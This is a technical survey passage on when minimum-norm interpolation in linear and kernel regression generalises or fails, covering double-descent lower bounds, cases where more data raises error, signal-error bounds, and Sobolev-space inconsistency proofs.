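The bounds above assume that the components of the inputs are independent. Close to n = p, interpolation fails without any such assumption, as Holzmüller (2020) shows in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*. The expected noise error of the minimum-norm solution satisfies

noise error ≥ σ²n/(p + 1 − n) if p ≥ n,

noise error ≥ σ²p/(n + 1 − p) if p ≤ n.

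The theorem assumes that the labels and inputs have finite second moments, that the noise variance is at least σ² at every input, and that Σ is invertible. It also assumes that X has full rank with probability one, which for n ≤ p means that the training inputs are linearly independent. The features can otherwise depend on one another in any way. For example, they can be the powers 1, x, x², …, x^(p−1) of a single number x with a continuous distribution.

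The proof is short. Let W = XΣ^(−1/2) be the whitened inputs, in which every direction has variance one. The inverse of the matrix C, whose trace gives the noise error, is

C⁻¹ = XXᵀ(XΣXᵀ)⁻¹XXᵀ = WQWᵀ,

where Q is a projection. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the eigenvalues of C⁻¹ are at most those of WWᵀ. This gives tr(C) ≥ tr((WWᵀ)⁻¹), with equality when all variances are equal or n = p. (The right-hand side, times σ², is also the noise error of the ideal interpolator, so the bound for p ≥ n applies to every exact fit.)

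The i-th diagonal entry of (WWᵀ)⁻¹ is 1/D_i, where D_i is the squared distance from the i-th whitened input to the span of the other n − 1. That span is independent of the i-th input and has dimension n − 1, so D_i has mean p − (n − 1). The mean of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the mean, so each entry has mean at least 1/(p + 1 − n). Summing the n entries proves the bound. The proof requires independent examples but not independent features.

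At n = p the expected noise error is therefore at least pσ². To keep it below 0.1σ², p must be at least about 11n, or n at least about 11p. No choice of features can keep the error this low when n and p are comparable.

For the spectrum with 50 large eigenvalues, the bound is 8.95σ² at n = 90,000 and 0.11σ² at n = 10,000, close to the values from the risk formula. But at n = 100 the bound is 0.001σ², while the formula gives 0.93σ². A bound that depends only on n and p is accurate at the upper end of the window but not at the lower end, which depends on the eigenvalues.

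The bound is nearly sharp for inputs with equal variances. At n = 100 and p = 200 it is 0.990σ², while the exact value is 1.000σ² for inputs uniform on a sphere and 1.010σ² for Gaussian inputs. Holzmüller trained neural networks to produce 30 features with the smallest possible noise error, and their error was no lower than that of inputs uniform on a sphere. Very close to n = p the bound is too low. With Gaussian inputs the expected noise error there is infinite, because rare samples with almost linearly dependent inputs dominate the average.

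The full-rank assumption holds for many common feature maps. Holzmüller proves it for polynomial kernels, for random Fourier features (cosines and sines with random frequencies) and for random deep networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, tanh and GELU. It can fail for networks with the piecewise-linear ReLU activation, because these networks sometimes act as linear maps.

The bound can fail without this assumption. Suppose every input is one of p perpendicular unit vectors, drawn at random. With n = p = 30 the bound would be 30σ², but the actual noise error is below σ². Some inputs then occur several times with different labels, so no exact fit exists. Least squares averages those labels, which avoids the large error that comes from having to match every label exactly.

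### When more data raise the error

For a fixed set of features, the risk can increase with more examples as n approaches p from below. Nakkiran (2019) isolates this effect in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, using Gaussian inputs with equal variances. In a simulation with p = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and ‖θ*‖ = 1, the test error of the minimum-norm estimator, averaged over 50 trials, first fell with n, then rose to a sharp peak at n = 1,000, and fell again beyond it. Below n = p, the signal error, 1 − n/p, shrinks as n increases, while the noise error, 0.01·n/(p − n), grows without limit as n approaches p. Their sum is smallest at n = 900.

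Nakkiran also calculated the effect of one new example. With equal variances the noise error is σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹), and a new input x raises the trace by

(1 + ‖(Xᵀ)⁺x‖²)/‖x_⊥‖²,

where (Xᵀ)⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Xᵀ and x_⊥ is the part of x perpendicular to all earlier inputs. This increment is positive for every data set, so when all variances are equal, each new example up to n = p increases the noise error. The squared length of x_⊥ is about p − n. When only a few unexplored directions remain, the new input is almost a combination of the old ones, and the fit needs very large weights to match its label.

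In Nakkiran's simulation, each new example reduces the signal error by about 0.001. At n = 500 it increases the noise error by only about 0.00004, so more data help. At n = 990 it increases the noise error by about 0.1, a hundred times the reduction in signal error. When the variances are unequal, the noise error can also fall as n grows. This happens between 100 and 2,240 examples in the spectrum with a gap, because the extra examples improve the estimates of the high-variance directions.

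The observation is older than this analysis. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat et al., 2020) traces non-monotone errors back at least to 1979 and mentions a 1991 study that related the effect in unregularised linear regression to the eigenvalues of the covariance. For Gaussian inputs, the exact formula of Belkin and colleagues shows that the expected risk can rise with n.

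Results that send n and p to infinity together do not show how adding data affects the risk when p is fixed. That comparison is between two finite samples, and random variation might hide the difference in their risks. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, therefore derived the distribution of the risk around its limit, without assuming Gaussian inputs. With p = 100, they computed 95 per cent confidence bands for every n from 1 to 200. For some pairs of sample sizes below 100, the band at the smaller n lies entirely below the band at the larger n, so the increase in risk is larger than the variation between samples.

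A ridge penalty removes the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs with equal variances, the expected test error of tuned ridge never increases with n. This holds for every p, every noise level and every signal. The best penalty is pσ²/‖θ*‖², which does not depend on n. At this penalty, written τ, the expected excess risk is the mean of

∑_i σ²/(g_i² + τ),

where g_1, …, g_p are the singular values of X, filled up with zeros if n < p. Adding a row to a matrix never lowers any of its singular values, so every term in the sum falls or stays the same. Any fixed penalty above the best one also gives an error that never rises with n.

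For Nakkiran's example the best penalty is 10. The table compares the excess risks that the risk formula gives.

| n | Signal error, no penalty | Noise error, no penalty | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

With 500 examples, the ridge penalty makes almost no difference. With 990, the interpolator is no better than predicting zero for every input, but tuned ridge has a tenth of the interpolator's excess risk.

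The guarantee does not extend to all data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a distribution with non-Gaussian inputs and uneven label noise for which even tuned ridge gets worse with more examples. For Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, they conjecture that the error of tuned ridge never rises with more examples. They derived a sufficient condition and checked it numerically in many cases, but did not prove the conjecture. They found another penalty for which the error never rises in this setting, but it depends on the covariance matrix, which one would have to estimate, for example from unlabelled inputs.

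### Several scales, several peaks

The spectrum with 50 large eigenvalues has another range of sample sizes with high error, which the table above omits. The formula gives a noise error of 0.24σ² at n = 10, about 3.1σ² at n = 51 and 0.93σ² at n = 100. Near n = 50 the interpolator has about one example for each direction with a large eigenvalue, much as it has one example for each dimension at n = p. The error stays finite because the 100,000 directions with small eigenvalues act as a weak ridge penalty.

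The height and position of such a peak follow from the risk formula. Suppose that B eigenvalues equal ℓ and that many much smaller ones follow, with sum S. Let q = S/(Bℓ) be the variance in the small directions relative to the variance in the block, and let s be the fraction that the interpolator learns of each direction in the block. As long as κ is far above the small eigenvalues, the equation for κ is Bs + S/κ = n, and v ≈ Bs²/n. Substituting κ = ℓ(1 − s)/s gives

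v = s(1 − s)/(1 − s + q).

The largest value over all s is (√(1 + q) − √q)², and it occurs at n = (1 + q)B. For small q, the noise error at the peak is therefore about σ²/(2√q). In the example, q = 1/50, so the peak is at n = 51. Nothing follows the last block, so there q = 0 and the noise error diverges at n = p.

A spectrum with three well-separated scales thus has three bad ranges. Take 50 eigenvalues of 1, then 5,000 of 10⁻⁴, then 500,000 of 10⁻⁸.

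| n | Noise error (formula) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24σ² |
| 50 | 4.5σ² |
| 500 | 0.22σ² |
| 5,050 | 4.6σ² |
| 50,000 | 0.22σ² |
| 500,000 | 99σ² |

The window calculation also applies between two peaks, with all the blocks already learned treated as the large directions. For example, the best n between the peaks at 5,050 and 505,050 is about √(5,050 × 500,000) ≈ 50,000. The error is higher at 5,050 examples than at either 500 or 50,000, so measuring it at only two sample sizes could suggest either that more data hurts or that it helps.

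Some standard kernels have such spectra. Zhou and colleagues study kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, with inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions or from the corners of a d-dimensional cube. The eigenvalues come in blocks of equal values, one for each polynomial degree, and the block for degree j contains on the order of d^j eigenvalues. For a cube with d = 100, the blocks for degrees 1, 2 and 3 contain 100, 4,950 and 161,700 eigenvalues.

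Suppose n grows like d^l. If l lies strictly between two whole numbers, say l = 1.5, the blocks up to degree 1 contain about d directions, far fewer than n. The remaining eigenvalues have effective rank at least of order d², which is much larger than n. The overfitting coefficient 1/(1 − v) then tends to 1, so the interpolator does as well as tuned ridge. If l is a whole number, one block contains about as many directions as there are examples, and the argument no longer works. The bad ranges of n therefore lie around d, d², d³ and so on.

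These peaks need not be high. Each block's total variance does not shrink as d grows, so q does not tend to zero as long as the later blocks have some variance. If the later blocks together have as much variance as the block itself, q = 1 and the noise error at the peak is about 0.21σ². If they have a tenth as much, the error is about 1.2σ².

When n stays fixed and the number of features grows, the error can have any number of peaks, as Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *Multiple Descent*. Beyond p = n, they choose the distribution of each new feature. A standard Gaussian feature can make the error fall, and a suitable mixture of three Gaussians can make it rise. They add that such curves are rare in practice unless deliberately constructed. For the sample size, they cite experiments by d'Ascoli and colleagues, who found a curve with three descents for random Fourier features. By Holzmüller's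 bound, the expected noise error in all these constructions is at least σ²n/(p + 1 − n) for any choice of features, as long as the model fits every label.

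## Error in the signal, and the effect of the noise level

The lower bounds so far all come from label noise. An interpolator can also fail on noiseless labels, because the tail directions that absorb noise also absorb signal. In direction i the fit keeps only a fraction s_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of the true coefficient, and κ grows with the variance in the tail.

### Too much variance in the tail

With five eigenvalues of 1, 10,000 of 0.001 and n = 100, as before, κ ≈ 0.104 and the fit keeps 91 per cent of the signal in each direction with eigenvalue 1. If the number of small eigenvalues increases to a million, their sum rises from 10 to 1,000, κ rises to about 10, and the fit keeps only 9 per cent.

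The noise error falls from 0.053σ² to 0.0005σ². But if θ* has length 1 and lies in the five large directions, the signal error is 0.83, compared with an excess risk of 1 for a rule that predicts zero for every input. The noise adds little error here mainly because the interpolator barely responds to the labels.

The effective rank r_0 limits how much any signal can survive. Since no eigenvalue exceeds λ_1, the equation for κ gives

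n = ∑_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) ≥ r_0λ_1/(λ_1 + κ),

so s_1 is at most n/r_0, and every other s_i is smaller still. By the risk formula, the signal error is therefore at least

(1 − n/r_0)² · θ*ᵀΣθ*

for every θ*, as long as r_0 > n. The last factor is the variance of the signal xᵀθ*, which is also the excess risk of predicting zero. At r_0 = 2n the interpolator loses at least a quarter of it, wherever the signal lies.

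### A proved bound for some signals

Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound of this kind without the risk formula, in the second half of the theorem whose first half bounds the noise error. It concerns Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise of variance ‖θ*‖²λ_1, which is the largest variance that a signal of length ‖θ*‖ can have. For every large enough n, every Σ and every length, there is some θ* of that length such that, with probability at least 1/4,

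R(θ̂) ≥ ‖θ*‖²λ_1/a_1, provided that r_0 ≥ a_2·n·log(1 + r_0).

The constants a_1 and a_2 are universal.

The proof is a counting argument that starts by rounding every label to a multiple of about 1/n. The label noise hides the rounding, so a method that learns from noisy labels can be turned into one that learns from rounded, noiseless labels. If d directions have variance comparable to λ_1, there is a set of well-separated signals whose size is exponential in d. But n rounded labels can form only about e^(Cn log(nd)) different patterns, for some constant C. Once d is a large enough multiple of n log n, there are more signals than patterns, so some well-separated signals produce the same labels and no method can tell them apart.

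This argument implies that any learning method would fail, but it requires many directions of comparable variance. A spectrum with one large eigenvalue and a long tail of tiny ones lacks these, and regression on the top direction alone would learn a signal in that direction well. The interpolator still fails on such a spectrum because the tail shrinks the fit, as a bound by Tsigler and Bartlett shows below.

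The matching upper bound on the signal error is a constant times

‖θ*‖²λ_1 · max{√(r_0/n), r_0/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)},

with probability at least 1 − δ. It follows from a short observation. The matrix I − P removes everything in the span of the training inputs, so replacing Σ by Σ − XᵀX/n in the signal error changes nothing. The signal error is therefore at most ‖θ*‖² times the error of XᵀX/n as an estimate of Σ.

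If r_0 = n/100, the upper bound is a constant times 0.1 and the lower bound gives no information. The lower bound also gives none when r_0 lies between a constant multiple of n and a constant multiple of n log n. So r_0/n → 0 is sufficient for the signal error to vanish, but the theorem shows only that r_0/(n log(1 + r_0)) → 0 is necessary.

The risk formula closes most of this gap. If k*/n tends to zero, the first k* eigenvalues add up to at most k*λ_1, which is negligible compared with nλ_1. If r_0/n does not also tend to zero, the tail therefore keeps κ above a constant times λ_1, and a signal along the top eigenvector loses a constant share of its variance.

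### The signal error direction by direction

Both bounds of Bartlett and colleagues depend on the length of θ* and ignore its direction. Tsigler and Bartlett take the direction into account. For the interpolator, their upper bound on the signal error is a constant times

∑_{i>k} λ_i θ*_i² + (S_k/n)² ∑_{i≤k} θ*_i²/λ_i,

where S_k is again the sum of the eigenvalues after the k-th. The constant depends on the tails of the input distribution and on how well conditioned the tail matrix is. The interpolator loses the part of the signal that lies in the tail. In a leading direction it loses a fraction of about S_k/(nλ_i) of the coefficient, and squaring this fraction and multiplying by λ_iθ*_i² gives the terms of the second sum.

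For the spectrum with 10,000 small eigenvalues and a signal of length 1 in the large directions, this expression is (10/100)² = 0.01, close to the 0.0093 from the risk formula. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues is a constant times √(15/100) ≈ 0.39, so it greatly overestimates the error when the signal lies in the directions where the inputs vary most.

The lower bound uses a randomisation. Fix the sizes of the coefficients of θ* and flip each sign by a fair coin. The signal error θ*ᵀBθ* is a quadratic form, and averaging over the signs removes every term that mixes two different directions. What remains is a weighted sum of the diagonal entries of B, and each entry is the signal error for a signal of length 1 along a single eigenvector. With a_i = z_iᵀA_{−i}⁻¹z_i, as in the proof for the noise error, the fit misses a fraction 1/(1 + λ_ia_i) of such a signal. It also puts some weight on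 other directions, which can only add error. Therefore

average signal error ≥ ∑_i λ_i θ*_i²/(1 + λ_ia_i)².

To finish, we need an upper bound on a_i, and hence a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of A_{−i}. This lower bound is not available for every spectrum, unlike the upper bound on the eigenvalues in the proof for the noise error, so the signal bound applies only to spectra with a wide enough tail. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because at p = n the interpolator recovers a noiseless signal exactly.

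If k is the first index with r_k > n, the spectral parts of the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most 4. The lower bound also applies to the spectrum with one large eigenvalue and a long tail. When r_0 is a large enough multiple of n, every eigenvalue of A_{−1} is at least a constant times r_0λ_1, so λ_1a_1 is at most a constant times n/r_0, with no logarithmic factor. The fit therefore misses most of a signal along the top eigenvector.

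For Gaussian inputs, the signal error averaged over the training inputs is the same for every sign pattern of θ*, so a bound on its average over signs also holds for each pattern. This is because flipping the sign of θ*_i has the same effect as flipping the sign of the i-th feature, which leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. The result agrees with the bound of Lecué and Shang, which holds for every θ*.

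### Four conditions for a vanishing risk

Signal and noise terms together give a full condition for benign overfitting. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, restate it as

σ√(k*/n) + ‖θ*_h‖·√(S_{k*}/n) + (∑_{i>k*} λ_iθ*_i²)^(1/2) + σ√(n/R_{k*}) → 0,

where θ*_h is the part of θ* in the first k* directions. The squares of the two terms that contain σ are the familiar noise terms. The other two require the tail to have little total variance compared with n, and to contain little of the signal. With a fixed covariance and infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues, both of these vanish by themselves as n grows, so only the noise terms can cause failure. They matter when the covariance changes with n.

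The term ‖θ*_h‖·√(S_{k*}/n) is cruder than the corresponding sum in Tsigler and Bartlett, which divides each θ*_i² by λ_i. If the eigenvalues and the length of θ* stay bounded, the two expressions tend to zero together. But if λ_1 grows with n, the cruder term can stay large while the actual error vanishes, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The same quantity appears in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), which bounds the test error for Gaussian data, including the noise in the test label, by

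(σ + ‖θ*‖·√(S_k/n))²

times factors close to 1. Expanding the square produces a cross term, 2σ‖θ*‖·√(S_k/n), although signal error and noise error simply add up on average. For the spectrum with 10,000 small eigenvalues and σ = ‖θ*‖ = 1, the expression is 1.73 without its extra factors, while the risk formula gives 1.06. The bound is good enough to prove that the excess risk vanishes, but it greatly overstates the excess risk at moderate n.

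### Signals along a large eigenvalue

The factor 1/λ_i suggests that a signal along a high-variance direction is easy to learn. Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, tested this idea on the simplest spectrum with such a direction, in which one eigenvalue is 1 + ℓ (the spike) and all others are 1. They let n and p grow with p/n → γ > 1 and derived the exact limit of the excess risk.

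The spike does not affect the noise error, which remains σ²/(γ − 1). A signal of length 1 perpendicular to the spike has signal error 1 − 1/γ, as if the spike were absent. For a signal of length 1 along the spike, their formula simplifies to

(1 + ℓ)·γ(γ − 1)/(γ + ℓ)².

A single eigenvalue hardly changes κ, which stays at γ − 1, so the fit keeps a fraction (1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ) of the coefficient along its eigenvector. The table uses γ = 10, where a signal perpendicular to that eigenvector has error 0.90.

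| ℓ | Variance of the aligned signal | Signal error | Share of the variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 8 | 9 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 80 | 81 | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.088 | 0.009% |

For a signal of fixed length, alignment with the spike lowers the risk only if ℓ > γ(γ − 2), which is 80 here. At ℓ = 17 alignment still raises the risk, even though the spike contributes about as much to the largest singular value of X as all the other directions do. For large γ the error peaks near ℓ = γ, at a value of γ/4. Li and Sonthalia therefore call overfitting catastrophic when γ tends to infinity and ℓ also grows, but more slowly than γ². Overfitting is tempered when ℓ is proportional to γ², and benign for an aligned signal when ℓ grows faster than γ².

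Much of this surprise comes from holding the length of θ* fixed. A stronger spike then also raises the signal variance, 1 + ℓ, so there is more to lose, but the share that the fit loses falls steadily as ℓ grows. With the signal variance fixed instead, alignment always helps. The threshold γ² also agrees with Tsigler and Bartlett, whose expression for an aligned signal is about (S_k/n)²/λ_1 ≈ γ²/ℓ. The term ‖θ*_h‖·√(S_{k*}/n) is about √γ at every ℓ, so relying on it would wrongly rule out the benign case.

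Li and Sonthalia also let the labels depend on the spike part of an input with weight α_Z and on the rest with weight α_A. If the weights differ, overfitting is never benign, partly because no linear rule can separate the two parts of the input along the spike direction, and the risk as they define it includes this unavoidable error. With a very strong spike, ℓ = p, alignment helps only if α_Z/α_A lies between 1/γ and 2 − 1/γ, so it can be harmful when the labels depend very strongly on the spike. They report that alignment also raised the error in experiments with non-linear models.

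### What the noise variance changes

For given inputs, the expected noise error is exactly σ² tr(C). The quantities k*, r_k, R_k and v do not depend on σ². Halving σ² therefore halves the lower bound on the risk, but if interpolation fails to generalise for a given spectrum at one positive σ², it does so at every positive σ².

The floor can still be too low to matter at a given sample size. Whatever the value of λ_i, the quantity λ_iκ²/(λ_i + κ)² is at most κ/4, so the risk formula bounds the signal error by

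‖θ*‖²κ/(4(1 − v)).

For λ_i = 2⁻ⁱ and n = 100, κ is about 2^(−100.5) and the signal error is below 10⁻²⁹‖θ*‖². The fast decay of λ_i makes the signal error tiny but the noise error large, at 68σ². The interpolator is therefore almost perfect without noise, and still very good when σ² = 0.000001. However, the noise error grows in proportion to n, so any positive σ² eventually makes the fit useless as n increases.

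With equal variances, we can compare the interpolator with the rule that always predicts zero. With γ = p/n > 1, the signal and noise errors given earlier add up to

‖θ*‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1),

and predicting zero has excess risk ‖θ*‖². The interpolator wins only if

‖θ*‖²/σ² > γ/(γ − 1).

The right-hand side is also the overfitting coefficient 1/(1 − v). For the interpolator to do better than predicting zero, the signal must be more than 11 times as strong as the noise at γ = 1.1, more than twice as strong at γ = 2, and more than about 1.11 times as strong at γ = 10. If ‖θ*‖² ≤ σ², the interpolator does worse than predicting zero for every γ > 1.

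For a stronger signal, with ρ = ‖θ*‖/σ, the best ratio is γ = ρ/(ρ − 1), which gives an excess risk of (2ρ − 1)σ². At ρ = 2, this ratio gives p = 2n and an excess risk of 3σ², compared with 4σ² for predicting zero. At ρ = 10, it gives p ≈ 1.11n and an excess risk of 19σ², compared with 100σ². The stronger the signal, the closer the best sample size is to p. In Nakkiran's simulation, with ρ = 10 and p = 1,000, the minimum was at n = 900, which matches the formula.

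### When good prediction requires nearly fitting the noise

When the noise is weak, an estimator can also do badly by fitting the labels too loosely. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, asked how much training error (the average squared residual on the training labels) a near-optimal estimator can have. In their basic setting the inputs have equal variances, p/n tends to γ > 1, and θ* is random with mean zero and covariance I/p, so its squared length is about 1. Their results cover all estimators that are linear in the labels, and extend to essentially every estimator if θ* and the noise are Gaussian.

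The best estimator here is ridge regression with penalty pσ². Along an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue ps, the labels have variance s + σ², and ridge regression leaves a fraction σ²/(s + σ²) of them unfitted. The mean squared residual along that eigenvector is therefore σ⁴/(s + σ²), which is always less than σ². For small σ, averaging over the eigenvalues gives a training error of about σ⁴·γ/(γ − 1), much smaller than the noise variance.

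The following table applies these formulas to γ = 2 and ‖θ*‖ = 1.

| σ² | Excess risk, interpolator | Excess risk, tuned ridge | Training error of tuned ridge, as a share of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 56% |

Interpolation does almost no harm at σ² = 0.01, but at σ² = 0.5 it is no better than predicting zero, which has excess risk 1 in every row.

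Cheng and colleagues prove that any estimator with more training error than the optimal amount predicts worse than tuned ridge. Once the training error exceeds a constant times σ⁴, the gap in risk is at least proportional to the training error. Their explicit constant of proportionality is small, about 0.0004 at γ = 2, but they also give the exact gap. For γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, an estimator whose training error equals the noise variance has an excess risk at least 0.0017 above the optimum. The interpolator's excess risk is only 0.0004 above the optimum, lower than that of every estimator with a training error above about 0.0025, a quarter of the noise variance.

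These differences are small next to the total excess risk of 0.51, nearly all of which is signal that cannot be recovered from 0.5p examples. But they do rule out the common rule of thumb that fitting should stop when the training error reaches the noise level. Mallinar and colleagues saw the rule work in a neural-network experiment, but the target there was a constant. When the signal is spread evenly over p > n directions, the training labels contain much more signal than noise in every direction the data span, so an estimator that leaves larger residuals discards signal.

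### A lower bound for large noise

The constant lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues holds only on average over the label noise. Chinot and Lerasle (2020), in *On the robustness of the minimum ℓ_2 interpolator*, prove a bound that holds for nearly every draw. They assume Gaussian inputs, but the noise can have any distribution as long as it is independent of the inputs.

Since the error vector θ̂ − θ* reproduces the noise at the training inputs, its average squared prediction there is exactly ‖ε‖²/n. The excess risk is the expected squared prediction of the same vector at a new input. It can be much smaller only if the vector makes unusually large predictions at the n training inputs. To limit how far this can go, they first show that, with high probability,

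‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖θ*‖ + 4‖ε‖/√S,

where S is the sum of the tail eigenvalues after the split index. They then bound the training predictions of all vectors that are this short and have a given excess risk r². If r² is too small, none of these vectors can reproduce ε.

The result applies when ‖ε‖² ≥ ‖θ*‖²S. For noise of variance σ² this means roughly σ² ≥ ‖θ*‖²S/n, so that the noise variance exceeds the square of the signal term ‖θ*_h‖·√(S_{k*}/n) above. Let k̄ be the first index beyond which the remaining eigenvalues hold only a small fixed fraction of S. Then, with probability at least 1 − c_1e^(−c_2n),

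R(θ̂) ≥ c_3‖ε‖²/max(n, k̄).

(Chinot and Lerasle print the minimum of n and k̄ in their corollary. Their main theorem gives the maximum, and the minimum would contradict the existence of benign overfitting.)

With p = 10n equal eigenvalues, k̄ is below 10n and the bound is a constant times σ². A much larger p does not necessarily lower the bound. Suppose the tail has about n directions of moderate variance, followed by any number of tiny ones whose total variance is small by comparison. The tiny directions have too little variance to absorb the noise. They increase p but leave k̄ at about n, so the bound remains a constant times σ².

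The bound improves on the noise term of Bartlett and colleagues in the probability with which it holds, not in its size. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, R_{k*} is at most a constant times k̄, so n/R_{k*} is at least of the same order as n/k̄.

For weaker noise, Chinot and Lerasle prove an upper bound on the excess risk equal to a constant times the larger of ‖θ*‖²S_{cn}/n and ‖ε‖²/n, where c is a constant and S_{cn} is the sum of the eigenvalues from about the cn-th on. The bound holds even if an adversary who has seen the inputs chooses the noise. It is at least about σ² for ordinary noise, so it cannot establish benign overfitting. However, by the limit mentioned earlier, no estimator can guarantee a smaller excess risk with a failure probability of only e^(−n). Both results of Chinot and Lerasle also require k* to be at most a small fraction of n. For spectra with no split index, the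 lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues still applies only to the average over the noise.

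## Smooth functions on low-dimensional inputs

The spectral lower bounds on the noise error do not cover kernel regression on a fixed number of input variables, because its features depend on one another. Proofs that interpolation fails in this setting use a geometric argument instead. A smooth function that fits a wrong label is also wrong at nearby points, and the regions where this happens fill a fixed share of the input space, no matter how many training points there are.

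### Kernels and Sobolev norms

A kernel K(x, x′) gives the inner product of the feature vectors of two inputs. The matrix XXᵀ then has entries K(x_j, x_l), and the minimum-norm interpolator is

f̂(x) = ∑_j a_j K(x, x_j),  a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

so nobody has to write the features down. The norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces it. For many kernels this norm measures smoothness, and one can study it without mentioning features at all.

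Sobolev norms make this concrete. Let d be the number of input variables. In this section k stands for a number of derivatives and p for an exponent, not for the number of features, which is infinite. The Sobolev norm of f is

‖f‖ = ∑ (∫ |Dᵃf(x)|^p dx)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over all partial derivatives Dᵃf of order 0 to k. If kp > d, every function with a finite norm is continuous, so it has a definite value at each training point.

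For p = 2 the norm is the RKHS norm of a kernel, and the definition extends from integer orders k to fractional orders s. The Laplace kernel e^(−‖x−x′‖) has s = (d+1)/2. The eigenvalues of a kernel of order s decay like i^(−2s/d). If the features were independent, the risk formula would give a noise error of (2s/d − 1)σ². The proofs below do not assume independence, but their lower bound is only a positive constant of unknown size.

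### Wide kernels and narrow kernels

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) gave the first of these proofs in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*. The inputs lie in a d-dimensional ball with d odd, and their density lies between two positive constants. The labels are a smooth non-zero function plus noise of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − O(1/√n), the excess risk of the interpolator exceeds a positive constant for all bandwidths of the Laplace kernel simultaneously, so choosing the bandwidth after seeing the data cannot bring the risk below that constant.

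The typical distance between neighbouring training points is of order n^(−1/d). If the bandwidth is at least of that order, the interpolator is smooth on this scale and makes an error of constant size in a ball of volume about 1/n around each of the n points. If the bandwidth is much smaller, the interpolator consists of thin peaks at the training points and is almost zero between them, so it misses most of the signal even when the labels have no noise. Rakhlin and Zhai show that, in this second case, the root-mean-square error is at least 18 per cent of the root-mean-square size of the target for uniformly distributed inputs.

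The theorem is stated for every odd d, but one step of the proof uses the mean of 1/r², where r is the distance to the nearest neighbour. That mean is infinite for d = 1, so the proof works only for odd d ≥ 3.

*Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) removed the restriction to odd dimensions and extended the result to all orders d/2 < s < 3d/4. The bound assumes Gaussian noise and holds for all bandwidths below 1 with probability 1 − O(1/n). The Laplace kernel falls in this range when d > 2.

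The main step bounds the norm of the function that interpolates the noise. The expected squared norm is σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹), so Buchholz needs a lower bound on the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, whereas the linear theorem of Bartlett and colleagues needed only an upper bound. If all points are at least δ apart, the smallest eigenvalue is at least a constant times δ^(2s−d). The proof replaces K by a smaller kernel that vanishes beyond distance δ, so its matrix on these points is diagonal. Random inputs include a few very close pairs, but removing j of the n points leaves the rest about (j/n²)^(1/d) apart. This gives a lower bound on all but the j smallest eigenvalues of the full matrix, and repeating the argument for each j bounds nearly all of them.

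Neither proof covers the Gaussian kernel, whose functions have derivatives of every order. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit, 2022) covers it, along with the Laplace and Cauchy kernels, for any bandwidth and any non-zero target function. However, it assumes that the inputs lie on a regular grid, which excludes close pairs of inputs.

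### The proof for general Sobolev norms

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) allow any exponent p ≥ 1 in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*. For p ≠ 2 there is no kernel, and the minimum-norm interpolator is not a linear function of the labels. They also consider every interpolator whose norm is at most γ times the minimum, for some γ ≥ 1.

Their inputs come from a bounded region with a smooth boundary, again with a density between two positive constants. The labels have light tails, and at every input there is at least a fixed probability that the label is a clearly worse prediction than the best one. The best prediction rule must itself have a finite Sobolev norm. Squared error with Gaussian noise is a special case. If

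d/p < k < 1.5d/p,

then for any failure probability and large enough n, every such interpolator satisfies

excess risk ≥ C·γ^(−pd/(kp−d)).

The constant C depends on k, d, p, the data distribution and the loss function, but not on n.

The proof starts with an upper bound on the minimum norm. Let δ_i be the distance from x_i to the nearest other training point. Place a smooth bump at each x_i that has height y_i and vanishes beyond distance δ_i/2. The bumps do not overlap, so their sum interpolates the data. The k-th derivatives of a bump of width δ have size about δ^(−k) over a volume of about δ^d, so the p-th power of its norm is about δ^(d−kp). With δ_i ≈ n^(−1/d), the n bumps add up to

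n · n^((kp−d)/d) = n^(kp/d).

The minimum-norm interpolator cannot have a larger norm than this sum of bumps, so the p-th power of its norm is at most a constant times n^(kp/d).

Close pairs of training points could spoil this estimate, since a small δ_i gives its bump a large norm. Karhadkar and colleagues control the sum with McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to a function of independent variables when changing any one of them has a bounded effect. A training point can be the nearest neighbour of only a limited number of others, so moving it changes only a bounded number of the δ_i. But each changed term can be as large as n^(2(kp−d)/d), up to logarithmic factors. The resulting fluctuation, √n times that size, stays below n^(kp/d) only if kp − d < d/2, which gives the upper limit k < 1.5d/p.

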